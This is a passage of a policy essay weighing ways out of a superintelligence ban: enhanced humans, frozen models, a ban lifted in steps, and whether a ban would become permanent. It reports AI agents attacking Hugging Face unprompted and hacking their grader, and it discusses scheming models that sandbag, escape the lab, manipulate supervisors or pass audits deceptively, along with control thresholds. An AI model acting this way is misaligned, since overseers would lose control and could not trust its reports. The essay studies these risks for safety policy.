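A large and well-funded field could still fail if some step in alignment is too hard for anyone now alive. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is likely, so they propose enhancing human intelligence while a government ban halts AI development. Many people "one or two steps" more able than Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would then spend years or decades on alignment. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they call this the most promising of several paths that do not rely on AI, though they are very unsure it would work. They also say that people who dislike the idea can still support the ban.

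The plan depends on the halt. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even much smarter researchers could solve alignment quickly enough if companies were still racing to build superintelligence.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on enhancement and blogs as tsvibt, is more certain. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* he calls it "the only way forward for humanity". He thinks handling advanced AI safely will probably require solving philosophical problems that today's population could not solve in the few decades available. He wants many people to have a level of ability that would occur naturally in about one in a trillion births, which is probably higher than anyone has ever had. He would stop there because going further would add to the risks of changing how humans come into being.

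Benson-Tilsen's claim is about what ordinary researchers can do in a few decades, so they might still succeed in a few centuries. But Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhancement might make a solution "possible at all", which suggests that more time alone would not be enough.

### Why more time might not help

Yudkowsky and Soares mainly object that people are not yet intelligent enough to judge reliably whether they have solved alignment. Alchemists had the same problem for centuries. They were repeatedly convinced that they were close to making gold, and they could not tell from their own thinking that they were wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first serious mistake with superintelligence to kill everyone, so researchers have to be right on the first critical try.

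Adding more researchers might not solve this problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one alignment proposal in a thousand would work, and that researchers approve every good proposal but also 5% of the bad ones. Out of a thousand proposals, they would approve one that works and about 50 that do not, so an approved proposal would have a 2% chance of working. Ten times as many researchers might produce ten times as many proposals, but the chance would still be 2%. If smarter researchers approved only one in 10,000 bad proposals, the chance would rise to about 91%.

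Ordinary researchers could do almost as well by checking one another. If three reviewers made mistakes independently, all three would approve a bad proposal 0.0125% of the time, and a proposal they all approved would have an 89% chance of working. But if they shared a blind spot, as the alchemists did, the second and third reviews would add little. The case for enhancement is strongest if existing researchers tend to make the same mistakes and smarter ones would not.

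Yudkowsky and Soares expect smarter people to notice when they are rationalising or looking only for evidence that supports their ideas. They cite Einstein, who worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before anyone could compare clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen similarly argues that people can solve many problems by trial and error, but have to understand a problem in advance when the first failure is fatal.

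History gives less reason to hope that intelligence protects people from error. Isaac Newton, one of the most able scientists who ever lived, spent years on alchemy. Einstein spent his last decades on an unsuccessful unified theory of physics. These examples suggest that brilliant people can still have unreliable judgement, though they don't show what people beyond the present human range of intelligence would be like.

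### Why they would trust enhanced humans more than AI

Yudkowsky and Soares describe humans as "pre-aligned". A modestly enhanced person would have much the same brain and emotions as everyone else. According to *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, other people could usually follow that person's reasoning and would have some chance of telling who was kind and who was "somewhat sociopathic".

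*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* adds an argument from similarity. If a mind's values depend fairly smoothly on how it is built, a small change to a person should produce only a small change in values. People also have long experience raising children. Voters and politicians can imagine a society with millions of Einsteins more accurately than one with millions of AIs. Enhancement would be slow enough for governments to respond, and the enhanced people would grow up in different families and countries, and no single company would control them.

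This reasoning applies less well to some kinds of enhancement. Carlsmith's main example was whole brain emulation, but Benson-Tilsen thinks a simulated brain is much more likely than a modified one to end up with distorted values. Its builders would have to fill in details they did not understand, and a partly successful emulation could itself be a dangerous advance in AI.

### What the reversal test can show

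Benson-Tilsen also argues that enhancement would reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. He thinks that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and he finds it implausible that people now have exactly the best level of intelligence for avoiding extinction. Making people more intelligent would therefore probably reduce the risk.

This argument applies the philosopher Nick Bostrom's reversal test, under which people who oppose a change in either direction must explain why things are best as they are. Benson-Tilsen admits that the argument is not a proof. At most, it gives a reason to expect some benefit from greater intelligence. It doesn't show how large the benefit would be or whether it would be enough to solve alignment.

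His first answer is also open to dispute, because a less intelligent humanity might never have been able to build superintelligence and would then have had nothing to align. This objection is weaker under an effective ban, which would prevent people from building superintelligence anyway.

Benson-Tilsen also challenges his own argument in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), which collects reasons why enhancement might increase the danger. He does not believe all of them, but says some give him pause. One is that laws, customs and whatever ability society has to control dangerous technology have adapted to people as they are. A sudden increase in intelligence could disrupt that ability. The present level might then be the safest in the short term, even if a higher one would be safer once institutions had adjusted. This is a better reason to enhance people slowly than to avoid enhancement altogether.

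### Whether much smarter people would keep ordinary values

*Positives of a future* responds to an essay by Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who thinks enhancement has "a deeper and more intractable alignment problem than AI alignment". He objects to the assumption that humans and their enhanced descendants have special access to human values that AIs lack. A reader replying to *New cause area human intelligence amplification* likewise fears that "unaligned" superintelligent humans could be more dangerous than AI, because emotion, tribal loyalty and bias drive human behaviour. The reader suggests offering free cognitive enhancement only to people who also accept moral enhancement, but recognises that somebody would have to decide what counts as a moral improvement.

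A reader responding to *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* would accept 1% of enhanced people being psychopaths, because the other 99% could keep them in check. Developers can easily copy an AI, by contrast, so one careless project might release a dangerous system that no one else could contain. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that the researchers would not have to be superintelligent themselves, only intelligent enough to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence.

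The argument from similarity is persuasive for small changes, but Benson-Tilsen wants people with intelligence far beyond the present human range. *HIA and X-risk part 2* warns that society might be worse at teaching such people its values and at noticing when they were mistaken or lying. The plan therefore has a milder version of the problem that MIRI sees in automated alignment research, where a helper smart enough to be useful may be too smart to supervise. It is milder because the helpers would start out as humans and governments could study one modestly enhanced generation before allowing further enhancement.

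### Whether they would also build dangerous AI

Smarter people could work on making AI more capable instead of making it safe. *HIA and X-risk part 2* distinguishes between companies' large training runs, which mostly need money and chips, and research into new kinds of AI, which mostly needs ideas. Smarter researchers would speed up the research more than the training runs. The research is also harder to regulate, because people can do it on ordinary computers. Benson-Tilsen adds that capabilities research can use many fairly clever people working in parallel, while alignment mostly benefits from a few extremely clever ones.

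This is a serious problem for a ban such as the MIRI draft, which relies heavily on limiting computation. An enhanced theorist might find a way to build dangerous AI with a permitted amount of computing power. The draft's limits on research would be hard to enforce against such a person, because ideas are harder for inspectors to find than data centres. Enhancement could also weaken political support for a ban, because a country that feared its rival's enhanced scientists might break the agreement and build superintelligence to avoid falling behind.

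Benson-Tilsen hopes that smarter people would see the danger more clearly and refuse to do such research. If most of the world's smartest people said that superintelligence would be lethal, others might find it harder to justify building it. They might also have less reason to try if human scientists were already curing diseases and producing abundance. But he recognises that very intelligent people can deceive themselves, and *HIA and X-risk part 2* observes that people join AI companies despite many public warnings.

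Careful selection could reduce these risks, but supporters of enhancement disagree about how much selection is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a "crack team" of enhanced people who begin "visibly altruistic and charitable" and work in a well-designed institution. They agree that people could reasonably worry about such a team seizing power. Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement would be available to everyone, because restricting it would be largely unworkable and morally fraught. An alignment institute could then choose whom to employ, but it could not stop the people it rejected from working on AI. If people were enhanced before birth, no one could judge their adult character beforehand.

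### Whether handing over the problem is any better than using AI

Some critics see little difference between making researchers smarter first and OpenAI's original plan to build an automated alignment researcher. Under both plans, minds meant to surpass today's experts would work on alignment, and today's experts would have to decide whether to believe the answer.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that researchers would know much more about an enhanced human's motives than about an AI's. Reviewers would then have less reason to look for deliberate traps, but an honest argument can still be hard to understand. If a ban ends only when scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe, unenhanced scientists might have to endorse reasoning they could not follow.

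Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced people would reach the point where their plans succeed whenever they expect them to. Others could test this indirectly, in fields where mistakes are harmless, by asking the enhanced people to predict the results of physics experiments or to design machines that work the first time. A long record of correct predictions would be good evidence of sound judgement, though on easier problems than aligning a superintelligence.

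### Intelligence without judgement

Intelligence tests may measure the wrong thing. *HIA and X-risk part 2* compares enhancement to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. Alignment research also depends on patience, humility and the habit of looking for ways a plan could fail, and these may have little to do with IQ. A reader discussing the piece estimates that several million people have an IQ above 145, yet almost none of them work on the danger from AI, and concludes that intelligence does little for strategic judgement. That may be too harsh, since many of these people may disagree about the danger or prefer other work.

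Benson-Tilsen answers that good strategy needs high intelligence and other rare traits that nobody has identified. More intelligence would greatly help people who have those traits, but would be a poor substitute for them. If one person in a thousand had them, most enhanced people could not help with the hardest work, but a large enhanced population would still include some who could. He also thinks the benefits of intelligence grow at higher levels. In *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification*, he claims that a rise from 130 to 160 IQ points does much more good for the world than one from 100 to 130, but marks the claim "citation needed". *SFF's HSEE grant round human intelligence amplification*, which focuses mostly on IQ, also expresses interest in projects to understand, measure and increase wisdom, empathy and sanity.

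Better institutions might correct overconfidence more cheaply. A research programme could pay people to look for flaws in its theories, record its members' predictions, and give more weight to members whose predictions were usually right. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably doubt that this is enough, since scientists already criticise one another and some still defend failed theories for the rest of their lives. But few alignment programmes have had decades to try these methods, so a ban would be a chance to find out how much better ordinary researchers could become.

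### People with plans of their own

A person enhanced before birth cannot consent to it. Benson-Tilsen lists this as a drawback and suggests in reply that parents could also give the child a disposition to be exceptionally healthy and sane. *HIA and X-risk part 2* raises the further worry that parents who choose enhancement may be unusually inclined to enlist their children in their own causes.

Enhanced children might not want to work on alignment when they grow up. If one in 20 chose the field, a government that wanted 500 enhanced researchers would need 10,000 enhanced people, and some of the other 9,500 might build more capable AI. The government could offer good salaries and interesting work, but forcing people into the field would be wrong and would give them a reason to resent the people relying on them. Enhancing adult volunteers would avoid much of this problem, if anyone found a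 way to do it.

### When enhancement would end the deadlock

Enhancement can break the circle only if alignment is too hard for ordinary researchers using permitted AI but not for enhanced ones. If ordinary researchers could solve it, enhancement would only end the ban sooner. If enhanced researchers couldn't solve it either, the ban still couldn't be lifted. Even if they could, enough of them would have to choose to work on alignment and do it honestly, and other scientists would need good reasons to accept their conclusions. Governments would also have to permit enhancement and keep the ban working until the alignment work was finished, even if other enhanced people were finding easier ways to build superintelligence.

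The obstacle would also have to be one that better thinking can overcome. If researchers already have the evidence they need but cannot see what it means, smarter people might work it out. If some dangers appear only in superhuman systems, enhanced researchers would have to predict them by studying weaker systems. Einstein's example gives some reason to think this is possible, but he had measurements of Mercury's orbit to explain, while alignment researchers might have no sign of the failure they needed to prevent.

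## The case for allowing limited AI help or lifting the ban in steps

The circularity argument depends on how the ban is worded, and drafters could word it differently. They could let researchers use the models that exist when the ban begins, or delay the ban until AI is more useful. Either change would undermine premise 3, because researchers would have capable AI while the ban lasted. Drafters could also raise the permitted level of AI gradually, which would undermine premise 1, because governments would no longer wait for a full solution before lifting any of the ban.

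### Whether frozen models are good enough

If humans could eventually solve alignment alone, a frozen model only has to save them time, and it can save a lot without being good at everything. Suppose again that human researchers would need 40 years, with 28 spent writing code, running experiments and reading model outputs, and 12 spent choosing questions and interpreting results. If a frozen model could do the first group of tasks ten times as fast but couldn't help with the second, the work would take 2.8 + 12 = 14.8 years. Doing the first group a hundred times as fast would only bring the total down to about 12.3 years.

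Researchers might also get more out of a frozen model over time. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a rough draft by the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who allow for narrow improvements that would make a model better at safety work without making it more generally capable. The MIRI draft would permit a little of the extra training this needs. But if some step in alignment is beyond every human, faster coding would not help, because the frozen model would have to be able to do that step itself.

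Scher and colleagues left frozen models in use because, in August 2025, running them did not seem likely to bring superintelligence much closer. Reports from 2026 suggest that this is no longer true of the newest models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. In September, he added in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help.

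The speed-up would probably be smaller under a ban, because Anthropic's staff can test an AI's ideas on far more chips than a ban would allow. But AI help could still speed up improvements in algorithms, which would undo the draft's limit on training compute sooner. If it doubled the pace of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a training run of a given size would achieve 81 times as much after two years, instead of nine times. METR's finding makes it hard to dismiss the possibility that frozen models could do this with small experiments, though it does not show that they could.

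Frozen models could also make the draft's restrictions on research harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to stop, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. A secret project that ran many copies of a good enough model would need fewer of those people.

A ban that began in late 2026 would give alignment researchers better assistants than one that began in 2025, but inspectors would have to police how people used them. The blogger starship006 (2024) described part of this difficulty in a critique of *A Narrow Path*, which would forbid AI from playing a major role in improving AI but allow trivial help. Starship006 would count code that searches for the best training settings as trivial, even though its purpose is to produce a better model, and expected companies to push against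 the rule as hard as they could.

Amodei's proposal to put outside evaluators inside AI companies might help. He says they could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. The AI Futures Project would go further and have rival countries see all of each other's AI research, which *Total research transparency would be nice* describes as the heart of the project's plan. That would expose a lot of forbidden work but also share any dangerous discovery with every party. Governments could instead lock away the newest models and leave only older ones in use, which would give inspectors less to watch but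 deprive researchers of some help.

Frozen models also have to be weak enough to be safe. Amodei worries about an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to, and they also tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. A ban that began a year later might freeze a much more dangerous model. Freezing a model would at least stop training from making it more capable, which would give researchers years to learn how it fails. But its operators could still run more copies of it or connect it to more tools.

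### The sweet spot

Governments could also try to choose the level at which AI development stops. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI does a great deal of good safety research but cannot cause catastrophic harm, even if it is scheming. To reach it, researchers must check that the AI's work is good and free of sabotage, and prevent sandbagging, in which an AI deliberately performs worse than it can. They must also stop it from taking other dangerous actions, such as copying itself out of the laboratory or manipulating its supervisors.

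The sweet spot depends on an AI's surroundings as well as its abilities. Good security reduces an AI's power without making it less intelligent, so the sweet spot can exist despite Carlsmith's warning about AI that is both capable and empowered.

Carlsmith expects that any AI able to escape human control could also do alignment research as well as top human experts. If so, somebody will probably have AI that can do this research at least some time before anyone loses control of AI. But he doesn't say how long, and two weeks would be of little use unless everyone was ready to stop. An AI that can do the research may also refuse to do it honestly.

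Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap names the two ends of this gap. "Min-H" is the lowest level of general capability at which AI could take over AI development and safety research, if it were also aligned. "Max-C" is the highest level at which people can still keep AI under control. By default, Greenblatt and Larsen would have a company stop at Min-H. Stopping earlier would mean less capable help, while going further would probably not speed up the research, because people would have to hold the smarter AI back until they understood its work. They would have the company stop sooner if control might fail before Min-H, or if it had time to work more slowly.

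A company following this roadmap would take a large risk. Greenblatt and Larsen wrote it for a developer at most a year ahead of its competitors, and they call a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome". They also expect real companies to do worse by building more capable AI too quickly. More time would help with both problems, which is why plans for a longer slowdown depend on governments.

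### Slowing down instead of stopping

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by how much political will they need. Plan A requires strong international cooperation and provides about ten years for safety work while AI improves slowly. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety. Plan D relies on a small team inside a company that gives it little support.

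The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, is a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *A short summary of AI 2040* describes the proposed treaty as an arms control deal that still advances research on aligning and controlling AI. Researchers would have AI help throughout the decade, so the treaty would not create the deadlock. It would also be much more permissive than the MIRI draft. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy might double every year during the "slowdown". Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, calls it the least bad plan he knows of.

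Amodei wants to slow AI development without halting it. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because learning about dangerous AI from the models of the time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he considers today's models well worth studying. He believes companies could greatly reduce the danger if they had even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability and used it for alignment. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause as short as five years might substantially reduce the risk compared with the current race, but say it might not be enough.

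In November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but proposed a legal speed limit on self-improvement. After finishing a new frontier model, a company would have to wait before using it to make future models more capable. The Straits Times reports that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days. This is a very short ban on self-improvement, and because it ends after a fixed time, lifting it doesn't depend on solving alignment first. The rule covers only work that makes future models more capable, so researchers could presumably use the new model for alignment work during the wait.

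Such a wait might not slow progress much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company needs 240 days to build its next model without AI help and 120 days with it. If it works without AI help during the wait, a 14-day wait adds 7 days to the project and a 90-day wait adds 45. The real delay would be shorter, because staff could still use the previous model. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, similarly complains in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically.

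### MIRI's objection to stopping later

Scher and colleagues oppose waiting to stop AI development because nobody can reliably predict when AI will develop dangerous capabilities. Suppose that AI becomes useful for alignment research at level 70 on an invented scale, and that experts think people will lose the ability to control it somewhere between levels 60 and 100, with every level equally likely. If governments stop development at level 60, they avoid the danger but get no help. If they stop at level 70, there is a 25% chance that they are already too late. There is a 75% chance that AI becomes useful while people can still control it, but nobody knows in advance whether it will.

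Developers can test each model after training it, but a dangerous model may already exist by then, and governments would have to police its use too. Scher and colleagues add that AI chips would have spread further by then, and that some governments might have built secret data centres.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project make a similar objection to Amodei's plan. Common Dreams reports their view that regulating models case by case would fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. Under such regulation, companies could continue to take risks with an official "stamp of approval". Their own organisation's Plan A has the same problem, since somebody has to decide when AI development can safely continue. A slower pace would give people more time to notice a mistake, but they would still need a way to recognise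 one.

MIRI's objection is strongest against a plan to stop at the last safe moment and weaker against stopping soon with a wide margin, which is roughly what its own draft does by setting a low limit on training. Governments may also miss the chance for an early ban. If they sign a treaty only in 2028, they will have to decide what to do with the models that exist by then.

### A ban that ends in three steps

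Scher and colleagues suggest introducing their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building measures. Governments could also withdraw from it in stages. Amodei proposes something similar for companies. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes his call to block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

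In the following invented example, governments begin with frozen models and then permit two new grades of AI before they permit superintelligence.

| AI that researchers may use | What they must show | What governments then permit | Years without AI help | Years with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen models | They can find faults that other teams have hidden in models, and can contain a grade 1 system | Grade 1, slightly more capable | 12 | 6 |
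| Grade 1 | They correctly predicted how grade 1 would behave, and can contain a grade 2 system | Grade 2, as good as the best human researchers | 20 | 5 |
| Grade 2 | They have a method for aligning superintelligence that independent experts accept | Superintelligence | 40 | 4 |

With the steps, researchers finish in 15 years instead of 72. With only frozen models, which double their speed, they would need 36 years. If the last 40 years of work included something that only a grade 2 system could do, they would never finish without the steps.

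Lifting the ban in steps avoids a deadlock because researchers can use the AI they already have to help show that the next grade is safe. Frozen models help with grade 1, grade 1 AI helps with grade 2, and grade 2 AI helps with superintelligence. But if researchers needed grade 2 AI to show that grade 2 was safe, governments would have to relax the requirement to show safety first or stay at grade 1.

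Anthropic has described a procedure that could supply some of the evidence. Developers audit a model at several points during training. If they see signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the training and try again. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans. A regulator could require them to report how often this happens, and could hide faults in other models to see how many the audits miss.

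Good results at one grade may be weak evidence about the next. Suppose a fifth of attempts to train a grade 1 system produce a misaligned one, and audits catch 90% of these and never reject an aligned one. About 2.4% of the systems that pass are then misaligned. If four fifths of attempts at grade 2 produce a misaligned system and audits catch only half of these, 67% of the systems that pass are misaligned. Developers who keep retrying until a system passes may select for the ability to pass audits rather than for alignment.

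The plan is most likely to fail if dangerous behaviour first appears at a higher level. A scheming AI might behave well, and so pass every test at grade 1, as long as it expected any attempt to seize power to fail. Amodei's comparison with bacteria also counts against lifting the ban in steps. If the models of 2023 were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about those of 2026, the same may be true of the models of 2026 and superintelligence.

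Smaller steps would reduce this danger, because each new system would be only a little more capable than one that researchers already understood. But researchers would have to take more steps, so the total risk would fall only if the risk of each step fell faster than the number of steps rose. For example, if each of three steps had a 2% risk of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 5.9%. With twenty steps at 0.5% each, it would be about 9.5%.

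Somebody must also be willing to refuse the next step. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and says it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. But the company sets that standard itself, and Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would learn that he could no longer build AI safely, or why he would then stop. An independent regulator would have less of a conflict of interest, though it would face pressure from companies waiting for approval. It would also struggle to reverse a mistake, because a country that had already built grade 2 systems could leave the treaty and use them to build something stronger.

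The step to superintelligence would remain the hardest. In earlier steps, researchers could rely partly on containment, which could work even if a system were misaligned. Containment would probably not hold a superintelligence, so researchers would need evidence that it would not try to escape. That evidence would have to come from weaker systems, as it would if the ban were lifted all at once, but lifting it in steps would mean that the strongest of those systems were closer to the superintelligence.

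## The case that such a ban is permanent in practice

Even if governments lift a ban in steps, somebody has to approve the last step, and many people doubt that anybody ever would. Some of them reject the ban because they think it would probably become permanent, even if it was meant to be temporary. Others would be content with a permanent ban because they think nobody should ever build superintelligence.

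### A prohibition under another name

Dean Ball's complaint about the "until proven safe" clause surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the October 2025 statement. In an exchange reproduced by Mowshowitz, Kokotajlo guesses that the drafters meant the clause as a compromise to attract people like Ball. Mowshowitz suspects that Ball would also have objected to an explicitly permanent ban. Ball has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

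A reader replying to Mowshowitz asks whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, ever met the statement's two conditions, and concludes that the statement would suppress AI "more or less forever". The reader's examples show that new technologies alarm people, but the alarm often fades. With cars and television, it faded after people used them, and nobody could use superintelligence under a ban.

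Critics who have published longer replies mostly describe a ban as a halt to progress and say little about how it would end. ITIF, an American technology think tank, predicts in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) that a ban would halt scientific progress, and recommends audits and incident monitoring instead. In *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Raus (2026) expects the bills proposed in the United States and Britain to stop AI models from improving altogether. That is roughly true of the Sanders–Casar pause while it lasts, but the 2025 statement covers only superintelligence. Mowshowitz observes that the statement's loudest opponents did not expect superintelligence within the next few years. If they were right, a sensible version of the ban would hardly have affected AI development in that time.

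Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) calls the ban futile because China, rogue states and criminals would continue development, and argues that only a "good" superintelligence could protect people from a bad one. This argument is hard to reconcile with the fear that a ban would be permanent. A ban that others ignore might last forever in the countries that obey it, but the world would still get superintelligence.

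### What it would cost never to build superintelligence

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what people would lose under a permanent ban, considering only the interests of those already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that learned to reverse ageing might prevent most of these deaths. In reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom says one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

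In his simplest calculation, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Let x be the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Building it immediately gives people a longer life expectancy than never building it if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

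That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Bostrom also considers people who value each future year 3% less than the one before. By his formulas, they should prefer an immediate launch to no launch only if the risk is below about 44%.

Waiting can also make superintelligence safer. The table applies Bostrom's basic model, without discounting future years, to a hypothetical case in which the risk starts at 50% and safety research reduces it by 10% a year.

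| When developers launch superintelligence | Risk that it kills everyone | Average remaining years of life for people alive today |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 700 |
| After 9 years, the best time in this model | 19% | 910 |
| After 37 years | 1% | 570 |
| Never | None | 40 |

A 37-year ban would leave people alive today much worse off than the best date would, but far better off than a permanent ban would. The circularity argument therefore matters much more if it shows that a ban would never end, rather than only that it would be long. But for people alive today, a long enough ban is almost the same as a permanent one. If researchers working without AI reduced the risk by only 2% a year, they would need about 194 years to reach 1%, and the average would fall to 51 years. Speed-up dependence could then be nearly as bad for people alive today as strict dependence.

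Bostrom also holds a version of premise 2. He expects a "safety windfall" once developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), because researchers could then study the real system and use its abilities to speed up their work. He assumes safety progress would be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and slower after that. In his models, the best strategy is therefore often to move quickly to AGI and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. A ban like the MIRI draft would stop development before the windfall. But he assumes the windfall rather than deriving it from his models, and critics of automated alignment research would dispute it.

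In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he finds "abhorrent". Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. In a preface to the paper, he adds that he left out the perspective that gives weight to future generations and aims to minimise the risk of extinction. His earlier work found that, from that perspective, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. That supports a long ban better than a permanent one, because a permanent ban would deprive future generations of whatever superintelligence could have given them.

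### The case for never building it

If nobody can ever make superintelligence safe, the ban should be permanent, and forbidding AI help blocks no solution because none exists. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* takes this view, citing the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He argued in 2022 that people cannot understand how today's AI works or predict what it will do, and so have no hope of controlling something much smarter.

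People's inability to predict what a superintelligence will do is a good reason to distrust one built with today's methods, but it doesn't show that no better method exists. People also don't always need to predict a system's individual actions. A chess player cannot predict a strong program's moves but can confidently predict that it will win. A safety argument needs a similar general prediction, and nobody has shown that making one is impossible.

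Many people who call for an outright ban do not claim that superintelligence can never be safe. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti says that slowing AI down would not reduce the danger and that only a worldwide ban would. Miotti runs ControlAI, whose earlier plan aimed to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, he says no technical solution is "in sight", which leaves open that somebody might find one. Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly reject permanence. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, from If Anyone Builds It, calls it a poor choice that would probably require "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities".

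A permanent ban could also rest on a view about who should run the world. In the debate that Shapira recorded, Max Tegmark said he wanted a future in which people stay in charge and AI remains a tool. Meta's chief AI officer, quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, opposes a "handover" of society to AI and wants the industry to question whether superintelligence is inevitable. Someone who objects to the handover itself might oppose even a perfectly aligned superintelligence, so progress in alignment would not change their mind.

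Supporters of a ban also think narrow AI could provide many of the benefits. Tegmark points to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helps drug discovery, and to self-driving cars, which he believes could soon save over a million lives a year. But most deaths come from ageing and disease, so medicine matters most. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from If Anyone Builds It, supports exceptions for medical AI with adequate oversight.

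Bostrom agrees that a medical breakthrough without AGI could greatly reduce the harm of waiting. He says it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. But he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and he expects medical progress from AI short of AGI to be slow because new treatments need trials and take time to spread. A superintelligence's treatments might need trials too, yet his models assume death rates fall as soon as it is launched.

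Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* replies to Miotti that restricting AI could block the tools people need against pandemics, asteroids and climate change. Its main example is a universal vaccine, which a specialised system might well be able to design. Narrow AI may therefore considerably reduce the benefits lost under a permanent ban, though nobody knows how many of them require more general AI.

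### Whether the condition demands proof

The 2025 statement calls for broad scientific consensus, and the word "proven" is Ball's paraphrase. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe. He wants developers to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as people do with most dangerous things.

Ball similarly says in Shapira's recording that the American aviation authority asks manufacturers for evidence about a plane's parts, such as whether the turbines meet a technical standard, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. He thinks such evidence is harder to specify for an AI that can do almost anything. He expects safety standards for general AI in the long run, but warns that standards written without practical experience tend to be unrealistic and burdensome. Tegmark points instead to nuclear reactors, whose builders must calculate that the risk of a meltdown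 is below one in 10,000 years before they start construction. The example also counters Ball's claim that people have to build a dangerous system before they can judge it.

Alignment researchers have no record of how superintelligence fails comparable to reactor engineers' long experience with pumps and valves. Tegmark and his students tried to calculate the risk for a form of scalable oversight, and he says the oversight failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. Researchers can therefore try to estimate the risk, but this failure rate is far from acceptable, and experts would dispute the assumptions behind a lower one.

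Tests would help only up to a point. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 10% chance of causing catastrophe passes each safety test 90% of the time, and one with a 20% chance passes 80% of the time. The safer system would have a 35% chance of passing ten independent tests in a row, and the riskier one an 11% chance. Regulators who saw ten passes would have some evidence that they had the safer system, but could easily be wrong. Bostrom says such tests are better at telling clearly terrible systems from those that are not obviously terrible.

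How long a ban lasts therefore depends heavily on how much risk its drafters would accept. In the invented case above, where the risk falls by 10% a year, researchers need 37 years to reach 1% and another 22 for each further tenfold reduction. That ban would be permanent only if its drafters demanded zero risk. But if the risk stopped falling at 5%, a ban that required 1% would be permanent too.

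Many countries banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996, and those bans show little sign of ending. Cloning raised moral objections that better safety could not answer, and some supporters of a ban on superintelligence have objections of the same kind. Scientists have ended a moratorium without proof of safety, though. In 1974 biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the following year they agreed to resume most of them, with stricter containment for the riskier ones. But they could begin with fairly harmless experiments, which would be harder with superintelligence.

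### Who would decide that the condition is met

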